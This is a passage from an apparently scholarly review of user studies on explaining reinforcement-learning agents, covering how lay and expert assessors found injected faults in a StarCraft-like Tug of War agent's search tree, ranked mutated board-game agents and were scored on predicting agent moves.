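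Other researchers have since planned tests that avoid some of these problems. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose giving a language model a deliberately broken agent and a method of explaining it, then measuring how well the agent performs after the model tries to repair it. The model gets no credit for a written description, and a control without any explanation method provides the baseline. The benchmark has no results yet, and Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that what helps a language model may not help a person.

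### Time and workload

The researchers expected the review to be more tiring, just as the most effective explanations had been in Four Towers. So they had participants fill in the NASA questionnaire at the end of the session, without its question about physical demand. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the five remaining scales (*p*-values from 0.13 to 0.88).

The workload may still have differed between the groups. Fourteen people left the questionnaire unfinished, 8 with the review and 6 without it, leaving 25 people with the review and 26 without. With groups of that size, there is a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. The groups differed most on the time-pressure scale, by about 0.43 standard deviations, judging from the published test result. A real difference of that size would matter to anyone planning many reviews,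 but it would probably go undetected in a study this small. The people who didn't finish may also have been the ones who found the session most tiring.

The review group worked for longer but did not report significantly more time pressure, which Khanna and colleagues see as somewhat contradictory. But a person can spend half an hour on a task without feeling hurried, especially when the next step is always clear.

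A review might even reduce effort, since the team devised AAR/AI to spare people the work of inventing a method. Dodge quotes Keiser and Arthur, who suggest something similar about after-action reviews. If the review saved effort in planning the search but added effort in answering questions, the two effects might roughly cancel out. The questionnaire could not show this because it asked about the session as a whole. The researchers say further studies should establish whether the review adds to the workload and, if it does, whether people use the extra effort to examine the agent more carefully or waste it on the procedure.

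### Limits and the researchers' replies

The researchers discuss several weaknesses and usually reply that each one affected both groups equally. This is a good defence of the comparison between the groups, but it is less useful for predicting how well the review would work elsewhere.

The researchers blame the low scores partly on the two-hour session, which was too short for people to finish the task. They think the comparison is still sound because both groups had the same limit. But the limit may have affected the groups differently. The review group worked more slowly, and a few of its members used labels to record that they had run out of time. With longer sessions, the review group might have moved further ahead, or the comparison group might have caught up if its members had some reason to stay.

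They also cut the search tree down to a small part that contained all the faults. Participants could zoom in or hide parts of it, but they could not open new branches. If they could, each person would have seen a different explanation, and those differences might have hidden any effect of the review.

This control required somebody to do part of the search in advance. A real assessor has a tree with thousands of predicted states and dozens of decisions to choose from, and nobody has picked out the places where something is wrong. A procedure for examining each row thoroughly works well when there are only a few rows and most contain a fault, but in a full tree it might use up the assessor's time on branches without any.

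The researchers left "problem" undefined to avoid influencing what participants looked for, but they accept that a definition would probably have changed the success rates. They told participants that anything they considered a problem was one, but gave credit only for ten particular errors. A participant who reported ten bad purchases, with good reasons, would have followed the instruction and still scored zero.

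Khanna and colleagues concede that exaggerating the faults probably affected how many people found them, but again in both groups. As a safeguard, they also exaggerated some faults more than others, and they saw no sign that the size of the change mattered. But with ten faults of several kinds, they could have detected only a very strong pattern.

The researchers' pilot studies are a better guide to natural errors. People rarely found the subtle ones, and no sequence of questions is likely to reveal an error that is too small to notice. The review could therefore help less with an agent's ordinary errors than with these enlarged ones. However, Fault 6, the only one the researchers did not alter, hints at the opposite. Forecasts that should have matched differed by a single marine, and only people with the review found the difference.

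## How participants searched for faults and what they missed

The best evidence of how people looked for faults comes from the 33 who used the review, since the scores from the controlled experiment show only how many faults people found. The web page logged their clicks, and they could label each problem they reported in their own words. Khanna and colleagues used these records to find out whether people began to see patterns as well as single errors.

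### What people wrote on the labels

Two researchers sorted the labels into eight categories, and a label could belong to more than one. For example, they counted "battlefield counting issues" as both a game concept and a counting problem. They agreed on 85% of a shared sample, and one of them then sorted the rest.

| Category | Examples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Game concepts | "suddenly immortals", "nexus randomly dies" | More than 120 |
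| AI concepts | "health prediction", "overestimation of ability" | More than 120 |
| Group names | "problem", "problem2" | More than 80 |
| Not a problem after all | "ignore this", "no issues" | 70 |
| Place on the display | "first row", "second action" | More than 30 |
| No real category | "bored", "cant understand" | More than 30 |
| Counting and sums | "number off", "nexus health calculation" | Fewer than the group names |
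| Out of time | "no time" | 6 |

The 33 people together wrote about 435 reports, so they seem to have labelled most of them, even allowing for labels that appear in two categories.

The researchers then compared each category with people's scores, which averaged 4.7 out of 20. Three categories had moderate positive correlations with the score: AI concepts (*r* = 0.54), counting and sums (*r* = 0.50) and game concepts (*r* = 0.46). The others had small negative correlations. These figures are imprecise because the study had only 33 participants. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.74 for AI concepts and 0.13 to 0.69 for game concepts, so the three categories can't be reliably ranked. The categories also overlap, since about half of the game-concept labels belonged to one or both of the other two.

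From the labels, the reports and the click logs, the researchers inferred a way of searching that went with each of the three.

### Walking through the agent's reasoning

People who used AI concepts seem to have followed the search tree much as a programmer reads through code, checking one step after another. Participant 119's clicks are the clearest example:

1. The participant went from the current state down to the second level of the tree.
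2. There they looked at the boxes one by one.
3. Box 8 apparently looked wrong, so they followed its branch further down.
4. They returned to the second level and carried on along it.
5. At box 12 they went deeper again.
6. They reported a problem and labelled it "bad decisions".

This way of searching is efficient because it covers a whole level and spends extra time only where something looks odd, but it can miss a fault beneath a box that looks ordinary. The log records only clicks, and Dikkala and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell where participants were looking, so the idea that box 8 aroused suspicion is the researchers' interpretation.

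This kind of reading led Participant 120 to a thoughtful objection that may be mistaken. The agent added a baneling building while assuming that the enemy would save its money, yet its chance of winning stayed at 98%. The participant labelled this "Action-prediction incompatibility" and wrote, "I would think it would increase". If the participant was comparing two steps along the agent's best line of play, the figure should not change, because minimax gives every step on that line the value at its end. The report also matches none of the ten known faults. Participant 120 scored 5, about average for the group.

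### Auditing the numbers

Other participants checked whether the numbers agreed. Participant 128, who used the label "number", complained that "the total marines are 9 but it only shows 6". This check requires no knowledge of AI and little knowledge of strategy, but the assessor must be sure that both numbers count the same thing. For example, the number of marine buildings a player has can differ from the number of marines alive on the map.

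Participant 104 checked a predicted battle in which the agent would lose three marines and a baneling while the enemy lost only one baneling, and objected that this "does not seem to add up if it was a fair game". The result is surprising but possible under the rules, because banelings beat marines and one could well destroy three of them. An assessor can see from the losses that a battle was one-sided, but needs to know the rules of the game to judge whether it was impossible.

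### Checking forecasts against the game's rules

Participant 137, using the label "Nexus health", wrote that the health bar of the enemy's bottom base is "low in the first state and then becomes full". This describes fault 3 exactly, and it is indisputably a fault under the game's rules.

An assessor can make such a report without any theory of how the agent works. Participant 111, one of the higher scorers with 12 points, reported a forecast with three marines too many. Asked why the problem had occurred, the participant answered, "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction." The students in the first study had mistakenly assumed that the agent had long-term plans, which it could not have. Checking a forecast against a rule avoids that risk, but it also reveals less about what the agent will do next.

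### From one odd forecast to a general hypothesis

A descriptive label can help an assessor find more faults. For example, "suddenly immortals" can be read as a note about a single box, or as a hypothesis that the agent's forecasts contain immortals that no building could have produced. An assessor can test that hypothesis by looking for the building behind every predicted immortal, which exposes both fault 4 (two immortals from one new building) and fault 8 (an immortal with no building at all). A label such as "problem2" doesn't suggest a check like this, because it marks two things as similar without specifying how.

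Experts have searched this way. Lam and colleagues noticed one forecast in which a base regained health, described the error in general terms and wrote a script to look for it in every tree from six games the agent had lost. The script found the error in four of the six games, shortly before the defeat, and in some cases the predicted health rose by more than 10%. Lay assessors can't write such a script, but they can look for the same kind of error by eye in the next row.

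Khanna and colleagues hypothesise that the review worked because labels led participants from one fault to another, but they do not trace any participant doing this. Their scoring would also have penalised people who found real errors outside the list of ten.

Labels could also help people remember what to come back to. Penney and colleagues had earlier cited research in which people debugged spreadsheets better when the software let them keep a to-do list of places to revisit. The review only partly allowed such revisiting, because reports on a finished row were final.

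### Why the correlations do not show that labelling helps

The most obvious alternative explanation is ability. Someone who understands the game and reads the display carefully will probably find more faults and also write more informative labels. Cause and effect may even be reversed, since a person who has understood an error can call it "health prediction" instead of writing "cant understand".

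The scoring could strengthen the link because half of the points were for describing faults, so people who were good at putting an error into words had an advantage in both the labels and the score. When a label was unclear, the researchers also read the accompanying report before choosing a category, and a clear report would have made it easier to recognise a concept behind a vague label.

It is also unclear what the researchers correlated. Their chart's caption describes the first quantity as "the scores in each categorization scheme" and the second as the participant's total score. If the first means the points a participant earned from reports with that type of label, those points are part of the total, so some positive correlation is almost guaranteed. If it means the number of such labels, participants who wrote more reports had more labels and more chances to score, which could also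 produce a positive correlation.

The comparison group had no labelling box, but the experiment never compared people who could label with otherwise similar people who could not, so it cannot show whether labels help. To test that, researchers would have to give everyone the review and randomly remove the box for half of them.

### The missing marine

Nobody in the comparison group found fault 6, although it was in the top row, which showed the agent's preferred purchase at decision point 15. After that purchase, the display branched into three possible continuations. In all three, the enemy put three marine buildings in the top lane and the agent put nothing there. The lanes cannot affect each other, so the three forecasts for the top lane should have been identical, but the third had one marine fewer.

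Each forecast is possible on its own, so an assessor who checks one box at a time, or follows one line of play to its end, will find nothing wrong. To find the error, an assessor has to notice that the purchases in the top lane are the same, remember that the lanes are independent, and then count the marines in neighbouring branches.

Even someone who saw the difference could reasonably have dismissed one marine more or less as luck, because chance slightly affects the fighting in the real game. But Lam and colleagues explain that the transition model does not simulate luck. It gives a single fixed forecast for each combination of state and purchases, so the difference must come from the model, in which a purchase in one lane has affected the forecast for the other. An assessor with no training in AI would have little reason to know this.

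Some people with the review found it, although none of the review's questions requires comparing branches. The rule about finishing rows may have helped them, since all three continuations were in the same row.

A better display might help more. The five experts in Lam and colleagues' case study found an error of the same kind using a tool that let them rearrange lines of play to compare them more easily. Khanna and colleagues mention only panning, zooming and collapsing in their display. Software could also compare the branches and highlight any lane in which the same purchases lead to different forecasts.

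For most of the other misses, the reason is unknown. The researchers had to count silence about a fault as a failure to find it, but a silent participant may have run out of time, never looked at the right box, or seen the error and thought it unimportant. Faults 1 and 2 also shared a box, where the agent predicts that it will have 21 marines in the top lane and that it will almost certainly lose. Someone who noticed the impossible army might have reported it and moved on, and the researchers found it hard to tell which of the two faults some reports were about.

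### Suspicions withdrawn

The 70 labels such as "no problem" and "ignore this" may not all be evidence that people reconsidered. Khanna and colleagues define the category as places that someone had marked as a possible problem and then cleared, but elsewhere they describe the labels as a way to record an "all clear" after looking through the display. A person could give an all-clear to a row that had never looked suspicious.

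The researchers say "a few participants" submitted unrequested reports that parts of the display had no faults. If those people wrote most of the 70 labels, the habit was not widespread. The form also offered "never mind" alongside "definitely" and "maybe", but the researchers do not report how often people chose it.

*ASQ-IT* (2023), by another group, recorded more directly how participants revised their hypotheses. It tested a tool that answers a user's queries with video clips of an agent's behaviour. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to work out what was wrong with simulated driving agents, eight with the new tool and five with an older one. They wrote down their hypotheses first and then used the clips to test them. According to a later account of the work, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), six of the eight people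 with the new tool revised their hypotheses, and four of those six improved their scores. The sample was tiny and the participants were not novices, but the design lets researchers see whether revising a hypothesis improved it.

The 70 labels cannot show whether people were right to drop their suspicions. Some may have looked again at a forecast and seen that it was harmless, while others may have found a real fault and then talked themselves out of it. The researchers could check by comparing the places people cleared with the locations of the ten faults.

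### When a report matches no known fault

Many reports earned no points because they did not match any of the ten faults, although the researchers had told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." Dikkala and colleagues write that the team wanted participants to judge the agent by their own standards and deliberately left the task loosely defined.

The conflict with the scoring is greatest for objections to the agent's purchases. Under Khanna and colleagues' definition, a purchase is a failure if someone sincerely thinks it is poor, and they chose the word "problem" to cover both failures and faults. But the list contained only faults, so participants earned nothing for reporting a poor purchase.

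Reports about the agent's reasoning, by contrast, can be false whatever the participant's standards are. If participant 128 confused buildings with troops, the complaint about nine marines was a mistake. But a report can also be true and missing from the list of faults. Participant 111 wanted to change the forecast for the bottom lane at decision point 10 so that it had three enemy marines, "to match the previous prediction". If the previous prediction was the forecast in a neighbouring branch with the same purchases in that lane, participant 111 had found a natural error of the same kind as fault 6, but one that was not among the five faults listed for that stage of the experiment, since none of them concerns enemy marines in the bottom lane. If it was the forecast for the round before, the extra marines could simply have been new ones from the enemy's buildings.

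Estimates of the chance of winning are harder to judge. Participant 106 used the label "overconfidence top lane", which could be a shrewd criticism or a misreading, and only the results of many similar games could show which it was.

The researchers could therefore have sorted the unmatched reports by using scripts like the one Lam and colleagues wrote to check claims about broken rules, and by asking experienced players to judge the objections to purchases. This would have measured more fairly how often lay assessors are wrong. It would also have been more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent, because a sound objection to how the agent spends its money may matter more than an impossible immortal that never affects what it buys.

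## Reviewing a whole game to find the decision that lost it

In the controlled experiment, the researchers picked the two decisions for participants to examine and cut each tree down to a part that contained faults. Someone who wants to know why an agent lost has to find the relevant decisions and faults without that help, in a game that may have 40 decision points, each with its own tree. Checking the 103,520 predicted transitions from a single lost game at one per second would take almost 29 hours. At ten minutes per decision, the minimum in the controlled experiment, reviewing all 40 decisions would take nearly seven hours. Stopping at every third decision, as in the first study, saves time but may skip the decision that lost the game.

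### How experts chose where to look

Lam and colleagues described how people who knew the agent well dealt with this problem. Three of its main software developers and two designers of its architecture and training spent about four hours, over several sessions, working together to find as many flaws as they could. They had the agent play many games against other agents from its training pool and kept 13 that it lost, expecting that bad reasoning had contributed to the defeats.

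For each decision, their software graphed the agent's estimated chance of winning with each of its 20 candidate purchases, from best to worst. If the graph looked interesting, they opened the tree. At first it showed only the agent's preferred line of play, and they could open other lines from there.

The team soon stopped examining early decisions, where most purchases led to about the same estimated chance of winning. Lam and colleagues think the similar estimates make sense because a strong agent can recover from a poor start. But the estimates came from the same network whose errors the team was looking for. A pylon or production building helps in every later round, so a bad early purchase could do lasting damage that the estimates didn't reflect.

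The team concentrated instead on decisions that were soon followed by a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning, and on decisions where the estimates varied sharply between possible purchases. Those variations meant that, by the agent's estimates, a great deal seemed to depend on which purchase it made.

The minimax rule explains why a sudden fall is a good clue. Because the agent already assumes the most damaging reply, any other reply should leave it at least as well off. If *a* is the purchase it makes in state *s*, then for every enemy purchase *b*

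*V(T(s, a, b))* ≥ *V(s)*.

The agent's estimated chance of winning would therefore never fall during a game if its forecasts and estimates were perfect and the fighting involved no luck. A large fall means that the agent was unlucky, that it had left a damaging enemy purchase out of its tree, or that a forecast or an estimate was wrong. It does not show that the agent's latest purchase was worse than the alternatives, because the position may have been lost for several rounds before the estimate fell.

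### What the experts found

Besides bases that regained health and lanes that affected each other, the team found three other kinds of error:

- *Troops from nowhere.* The agent predicted two enemy immortals in the bottom lane, although the enemy had no building to produce them. The team suspected that the agent had met few immortals in that lane during training, because it rarely used them there itself.
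- *Play after the end of the game.* The agent predicted that its own bottom base would have almost no health left at decision point 26, but went on to predict a state for decision point 27 and gave itself some chance of winning from there. Minimax carried this value back to the present, so a line that ended in defeat could rank above a better purchase.
- *Similar positions with different endings.* Two almost identical lines of play led to almost identical states. In one the agent expected to win by destroying the enemy's top base, and in the other by destroying the bottom base.

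These are faults in the agent's reasoning, and Lam and colleagues note that they did not necessarily show in what the agent bought. None of their examples traces a defeat to a particular purchase. They do not report how many decisions the team opened without finding anything, and the team did not examine a random set for comparison. The two search strategies are sensible, but nobody has measured how much better they are than picking decisions at random.

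The experts' results cannot show how much better they were than lay assessors, because the two studies differed in almost every way. The experts worked as a team for twice as long as a session of the controlled experiment, chose which decisions to assess, could open new branches and had no list of known faults to score against. The lay participants worked alone on a fixed part of the tree, with mostly exaggerated faults.

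The kinds of error allow a limited comparison. All five kinds the experts described are among the ten faults in the controlled experiment, partly because Khanna and colleagues used the experts' analysis to compile the list. Between them, the lay participants with the review found all ten. So people without training in AI can sometimes recognise the same kinds of error as the agent's developers, at least when the errors are large and already on the screen. These participants did not have to choose which decisions to examine, which had been a large part of the experts' work.

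### A review at three levels

Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?* (2021), present a version of AAR/AI that helps lay assessors choose which decision to examine. The assessor reviews the whole game, then one decision, then the agent's explanation of it, rather than starting with a decision somebody else has picked. At each level, the assessor can ask what should have happened, what did happen and why.

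| Level | What the assessor sees | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Whole game | Charts of base health, the troops in each lane and the estimated chances of winning | Notes interesting patterns and chooses *when* to look more closely |
| One decision | A replay, and a summary comparing the agent's prediction with what happened | Predicts the agent's purchase, watches it, describes it and suggests a reason |
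| One explanation | The search tree, with most branches closed | Follows the agent's reasoning and reports anything unexpected |

One of the charts lets people use the experts' method even if they have never heard of it. For every decision point, it plots the agent's estimated chance of winning with each purchase considered. A tight cluster of dots near the top means the estimate is high whatever the agent buys. The experts looked for decisions where the dots are widely scattered.

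To avoid overwhelming people, the tool also keeps most of the tree closed at first. A sentence sums up the expected result, such as a 99.3% chance of winning after buying four marines, and the assessor needs to open a row only to see the predicted states behind that figure. An assessor who wants a quick look can read the summary of each decision and skip the replay.

### Jane's investigation

Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imaginary user, Jane, who knows StarCraft II but not AI, and a game their agent lost.

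Jane starts with the charts for the whole game. The agent's bottom base begins to lose health rapidly at decision point 13. The two sides have similar forces in the top lane, but the enemy starts to pull ahead in the bottom lane around decision point 11. She writes that the agent "missed the threat in the bottom lane".

Jane turns to decision point 11, where the agent had predicted a single immortal but the enemy bought nine marines in the bottom lane. She expects the agent to respond in the bottom lane at decision point 12, because it needs to stop the marines and the enemy's base there is already weak. In the replay, she sees the agent buy troops in the top lane instead. She writes that the agent may have decided to race, trying to win in the top lane before it loses in the bottom.

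The tree for decision point 12 gives most purchases, including many in the bottom lane, a 98% to 99% chance of winning. Jane concludes that the agent detected the threat but underestimated its urgency. She blames the defeat on the purchase in the top lane and recommends more training for games in which the agent is strong in one lane and slightly behind in the other.

She then looks for other problems. The chart of estimated chances shows that the agent was confident about nearly every purchase until decision point 13, when the estimates began to vary widely. She finds two purchases in the tree for that decision that differ by one marine. The agent estimates a 98.7% chance of winning with the extra marine and 0.5% without it. She reports, "Very similar actions, very different outcomes," and suggests that the transition model is too sensitive to marines.

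This last discovery looks like fault 1 in the controlled experiment, which the researchers created by replacing a predicted win with a loss. Tabatabai and colleagues base their scenario on what they found in their trained agent. If they did not alter the agent's estimates, it could produce reversals this extreme by itself, and fault 1 was less artificial than it seems.

Jane may have blamed the wrong component, though. If the transition model were too sensitive to one marine, it would predict two very different states. If the predicted states were nearly the same, the error would be in the leaf evaluator, where Khanna and colleagues placed fault 1. Jane could check by comparing the two states, but the scenario ends before she does.

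A usage scenario like this shows how somebody could use a tool but does not measure anyone's performance. The researchers wrote Jane's observations themselves, so she never follows a false lead, misreads a chart or runs out of time, and they did not test whether real users would choose the same decisions. *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, the tool's page in XAITK's online collection of explainable-AI software, describes a demonstration video with the same two uses: finding the decision that lost a game and finding errors in the agent's reasoning. According to the page, the developers believe the review would help in other domains, but they built this interface only for Tug of War.

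### Did decision point 12 lose the game?

Jane has found a plausible cause of the defeat, but her evidence is weaker than the scenario suggests. Bottom-lane purchases were among the agent's best options, but most other purchases were too, so their high values do not show that the agent had detected a threat there. The agent was about to lose, yet it predicted a win for almost any purchase. That prediction was a serious error, and would have been one even if the agent had bought banelings in the bottom lane.

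The mismatch at decision point 11 is also ambiguous. The immortal was the agent's worst case rather than its best guess. Nine marine buildings cost 450 minerals, and a player with all three pylons receives only 325 per round, so the enemy must have saved minerals from earlier rounds. The agent could not see those savings, so it may have had no good way to foresee such a large purchase.

Jane does not know what would have happened if the agent had defended the bottom lane at decision point 12. The enemy's new buildings would have kept producing nine marines every round, and one purchase might not have been enough to stop them. In that case, the agent might have needed to strengthen the lane several rounds earlier, before anything on the charts looked wrong.

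To find out, researchers could return to decision point 12, replace the agent's purchase with a defensive one and play on. Chance affects the fighting, so they would need to repeat this many times with both purchases. Distinguishing a 60% chance of winning from a 50% chance, for example, would take roughly 400 games with each purchase. That should be feasible, since Lam and colleagues mention that such agents play millions of games in training. But neither Lam and colleagues nor Tabatabai and colleagues report such a test.

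Even this test might not identify one decision that lost the game. Suppose the agent neglects the bottom lane in two successive rounds, and defending it in either round would have saved the base. Changing either decision then reverses the result, so the test gives no reason to blame one over the other. If saving the base required defending the lane in both rounds, changing only one decision makes no difference, so testing decisions one at a time would miss both mistakes.

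### When results come only after a chain of decisions

When a reward comes only after many actions, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. Researchers who train agents call this the *credit assignment problem*, and people have the same difficulty. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how players changed their strategy after winning or losing a game that took several decisions.

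They recruited 30 people who played video games and analysed data from 26 of them. Each participant commanded a naval force with five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the participant had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft would defend their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI adviser made a recommendation about defence and another about attack. After two practice games, everyone played six games that counted.

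In these games, defence timing had a large effect on the score, and attack timing had a smaller one. An aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes, and players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together, so players had to learn when to overrule it.

After a bad game, many players changed the timing of their attack, which mattered less than their overall strategy. Among those who kept the same strategy, players who had attacked early often attacked late in the next game, while after a good game they more often kept their timing (*p* = 0.002). Players also became more cautious after heavy defeats than after clear wins (*p* = 0.043), but the difference was not significant when the researchers included milder results (*p* = 0.135). Parakh and Feigh conclude that people often failed to identify which decisions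 had caused a poor result and corrected the wrong ones.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers asked participants what had gone wrong but did not analyse the answers, and instead inferred their beliefs from their next moves. A player who attacks later keeps aircraft in reserve, and might do so because the defence had failed. Parakh and Feigh also acknowledge that the "best" strategy was only the one that had scored highest in these games.

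The experiment also cannot show that the delay caused the mistakes, because no group received its results sooner. Players could even see a running score during the game.

The statistics also warrant caution. Each person contributed several pairs of games, but the published models do not appear to account for this. The model of attack timing implies an average of 5.5 "transitions" from early attack after a bad game. With only two timings, there is only one way to switch from early attack, so a count of switches should be a whole number. The figure may be the average of two counts, the players who switched and those who did not, in which case the test does not measure switching alone.

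### When to ask why

The experiment is still a useful warning for AAR/AI, although its participants made their own decisions under time pressure, while an assessor has several minutes to study someone else's. In the first AAR/AI study, students had to explain three rounds in a single answer, so a student who blamed the wrong purchase could not easily discover the mistake. In the controlled experiment, participants were asked for a reason after a single round, so it was at least clear which decision they were explaining.

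Assessors can also miss a mistake if they are asked about the decision too early. In Jane's game, the enemy bought its marines at decision point 11, but the agent's base did not begin its steep decline until decision point 13. An assessor who had to judge the agent's response after one round might have seen nothing wrong with it.

A review could ask the assessor to explain each purchase straight after the round and then, after several rounds, to say which of those explanations the results had changed. The earlier answers would record what the assessor thought before knowing the outcome, making it harder to blame whichever decision came just before the damage. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same three rounds and asking one group for reasons after every round and the other only at the end. They could then replay the game with different purchases to see which group had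 more often identified the decision that mattered.

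## Later studies with board games: ranking agents and scoring predictions

In the Tug of War studies, each assessor judged a single agent, and reviewing just two of its decisions could take most of a two-hour session. But people often have to choose between several agents, and may need a second choice if the best one costs too much. To study such choices, some of the same researchers switched to a game simple enough to watch many times in one sitting.

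*How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. Two agents take turns placing pieces on a board of nine columns and four rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. For each of the 36 squares, the agent's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw if the agent plays there. The square's score is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, so a 60% chance of winning and a 35% chance of losing give a score of 0.25. The agent then picks a square partly at random, strongly favouring high scores.

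This agent does not build a search tree, so its explanations are model-free. Its network was trained on games that the software finished with random moves, so the scores take little account of the opponent's clever replies.

### Damaging an agent on purpose

To score people's judgements of agents, researchers need agents whose quality they know. Dodge suggests in the dissertation that researchers who can alter an agent in a controlled way can judge a review process by whether it exposes the alteration. The idea comes from mutation testing in software engineering, where programmers make small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, to check whether their tests detect the changes.

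The team trained one agent until it won 98.2% of its games against a player that moved at random. They then made 24 "mutants" by copying the agent's network and adding random noise to the numbers in one of its six layers, using four amounts of noise for each layer. They kept five mutants of differing strength, added the original agent, and had every pair play 1,000 games to establish the true order.

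| Agent | Noise added (standard deviation) | Games won in the tournament | Games won against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 89% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 76% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 54% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 40% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 29% | 81.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 10% | 48.0% |

The true order depends partly on the opponents. Agent 5 finished below agent 4 in the tournament but did better against the random player. Agent 3 beat agent 4 by only 526 games to 474, a margin that chance could easily produce. It ranked higher because it did better against agents 1, 2 and 5. Someone who watched only agents 3 and 4 play each other could hardly have told from the results which was better.

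Mutation takes little effort and works on almost any neural network. But as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge, noise may resemble random errors more than systematic ones. The Tug of War agent's impossible forecasts followed patterns. For example, it predicted that bases would regain health when it was close to defeat. A person who can tell a slightly damaged agent from a badly damaged one might still miss a weakness that appears only in certain positions.

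### Ten people rank six agents

Ten people, working one at a time, had up to two hours to rank the six agents from best to worst. They chose which agents should play each other and could step through each game using three charts of the agent's scores:

- *Scores Through-Time* has a column for each of the agent's decisions, showing its scores for all 36 squares.
- *Scores On-the-Board* has a small chart for each square, showing how its score changed during the game.
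- *Scores Best-to-Worst* sorts the scores at each decision from highest to lowest.

The researchers kept most of AAR/AI but applied it to whole games instead of single decisions. A tutorial covered the rules and the agents' objectives. After each game, participants wrote what had happened, what was good, bad or interesting, whether the explanation helped them understand the agent's reasons, and what they would change. They also rated both players' expertise from 1 to 5. The final ranking served as the overall lesson.

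The researchers left out step 3, in which the assessor says what should happen, because for a whole game the answer is just that the agent should win. They could have asked who *would* win instead, so that each game tested the participant's current ranking, much as each round of Tug of War tests a hypothesis about the agent. One participant, P09, who ranked all six agents correctly, did something similar unprompted. P09 wrote out a provisional ranking, drew a diagram of the results so far and chose further games to fill the gaps.

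So did one other person, P04. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in the correct position, whereas random guessing would average one. The researchers also added up how many places each agent was from its true rank. This total averaged about 4 per person, compared with 11.7 for a random order. Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven placed the worst, but only three got either agent 3 or agent 4 right.

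Dodge and colleagues describe this difficulty using the term *resolution*, from microscopy. An explanation has high resolution if it lets people distinguish agents that are nearly alike. The researchers propose measuring resolution by how accurately people rank agents using the explanation.

### Reading the charts or counting the wins

The ranking task can measure an explanation only if people use the explanation to rank. In this study they could also count wins, and the most accurate participants watched a lot of games. Four people watched many games quickly, and their total ranking error averaged 2 places. Five watched fewer games more carefully, and their total error averaged more than 5. P04 watched 34 games, including one in which the best agent lost to the worst, and still ranked both correctly. P10 ranked the best agent third after seeing it lose to agent 3.

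Participants who watched many games often wrote that nothing in the explanation had helped, although they had the charts open and seemed to look at them. No group saw only the games, so we can't tell how much the charts contributed. They may have helped with the hardest pair, since P09 ranked agent 3 above agent 4 after finding that agent 3's decisions, as shown in the charts, "made a lot of sense".

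The researchers also could not identify the best chart, because participants chose which charts to use and used them very differently. P04 used Scores Through-Time almost exclusively because it resembled the win-probability graphs in sports coverage, while others switched between charts. The researchers calculated a resolution for each combination of charts, but only to demonstrate the method, and some of the figures are based on one person.

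P06 used the charts most methodically, keeping a game open for each agent, advancing all the games two moves at a time and comparing the agents at the same stage. P06 first thought that a steep slope in the Best-to-Worst chart was the sign of a good agent, but dropped the idea after seeing the charts change over several moves. The researchers handed out the review form at the end of each game, which did not suit P06's approach of learning by comparing games in progress. Dodge and colleagues suggest that a review tool should present its questions at times that fit the assessor's own strategy.

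Memory was also a problem. P08 kept a list of winners but not of losers, and later thought the worst agent had hardly played, though it had been in three of the seven games P08 had watched.

The expertise ratings participants gave after each game, averaged over all ten people, followed the true order more closely than the final rankings did, perhaps because people judge better while the game is fresh. But averaging cancels individual mistakes, so a fair comparison would average the final rankings too.

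### Why right or wrong is a poor score for a prediction

Predicting an agent's next move is the other obvious test of whether someone understands it. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, argue that marking predictions right or wrong works badly when there are many possible moves. As an invented example, suppose the agent plays the square it scores highest, and four people had predicted different squares.

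| Predicted square | Agent's score for it | Right or wrong | Loss in value | Loss in rank | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice | 0.21 | Right | 0 | 0 | A |
| Its 2nd choice | 0.20 | Wrong | 0.01 | 1 | A |
| Its 12th choice | 0.05 | Wrong | 0.16 | 11 | C |
| Its 30th choice | −0.60 | Wrong | 0.81 | 29 | F |

Right-or-wrong scoring gives zero to both the second person, who judged the position almost exactly as the agent did, and the fourth, who picked a square the agent rates very low. If everyone in one group predicted the second-best square and everyone in another predicted the thirtieth-best, the two groups would appear to understand the agent equally badly.

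The agent's own scores provide a way to give partial credit. Let *m* be the agent's move and *p* the predicted one, and write *V* for a square's score and *R* for its rank, counting the best square as 1. Then

loss in value = *V(m)* − *V(p)*, and loss in rank = *R(p)* − *R(m)*.

The letter grades group the ranks into bands of four, so the agent's top four squares get an A and any square ranked below sixteenth gets an F.

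Mistakes with the same loss in rank can have different losses in value. In one position that Koujalgi and colleagues used, the agent scored its best two squares 0.2118 and 0.2009, and in another it scored them 0.2438 and 0.2011. Predicting the second-best square gives a loss of one rank in both positions, but the loss in value is 0.0109 in the first and 0.0427, about four times as much, in the second. Loss in value is more informative when the scores have a clear meaning, as they do here, while ranks are easier to compare when the scores have no clear meaning.

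Partial credit also reduces the effect of luck. The agent chooses partly at random, so it may not play the square it scored highest, and right-or-wrong scoring would then penalise someone who had named that square. Under the standard formula for this kind of choice, the published settings would make the agent only about 1.1 times as likely to play the square scored 0.2118 as the one scored 0.2009.

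### What partial credit changed

Koujalgi and colleagues tried the measures on 86 people who did not study computer science. They randomly assigned these people to eight groups, which saw none, one, two or all three of the charts from the ranking study. Participants watched an agent play three games and then predicted four of its moves in another game.

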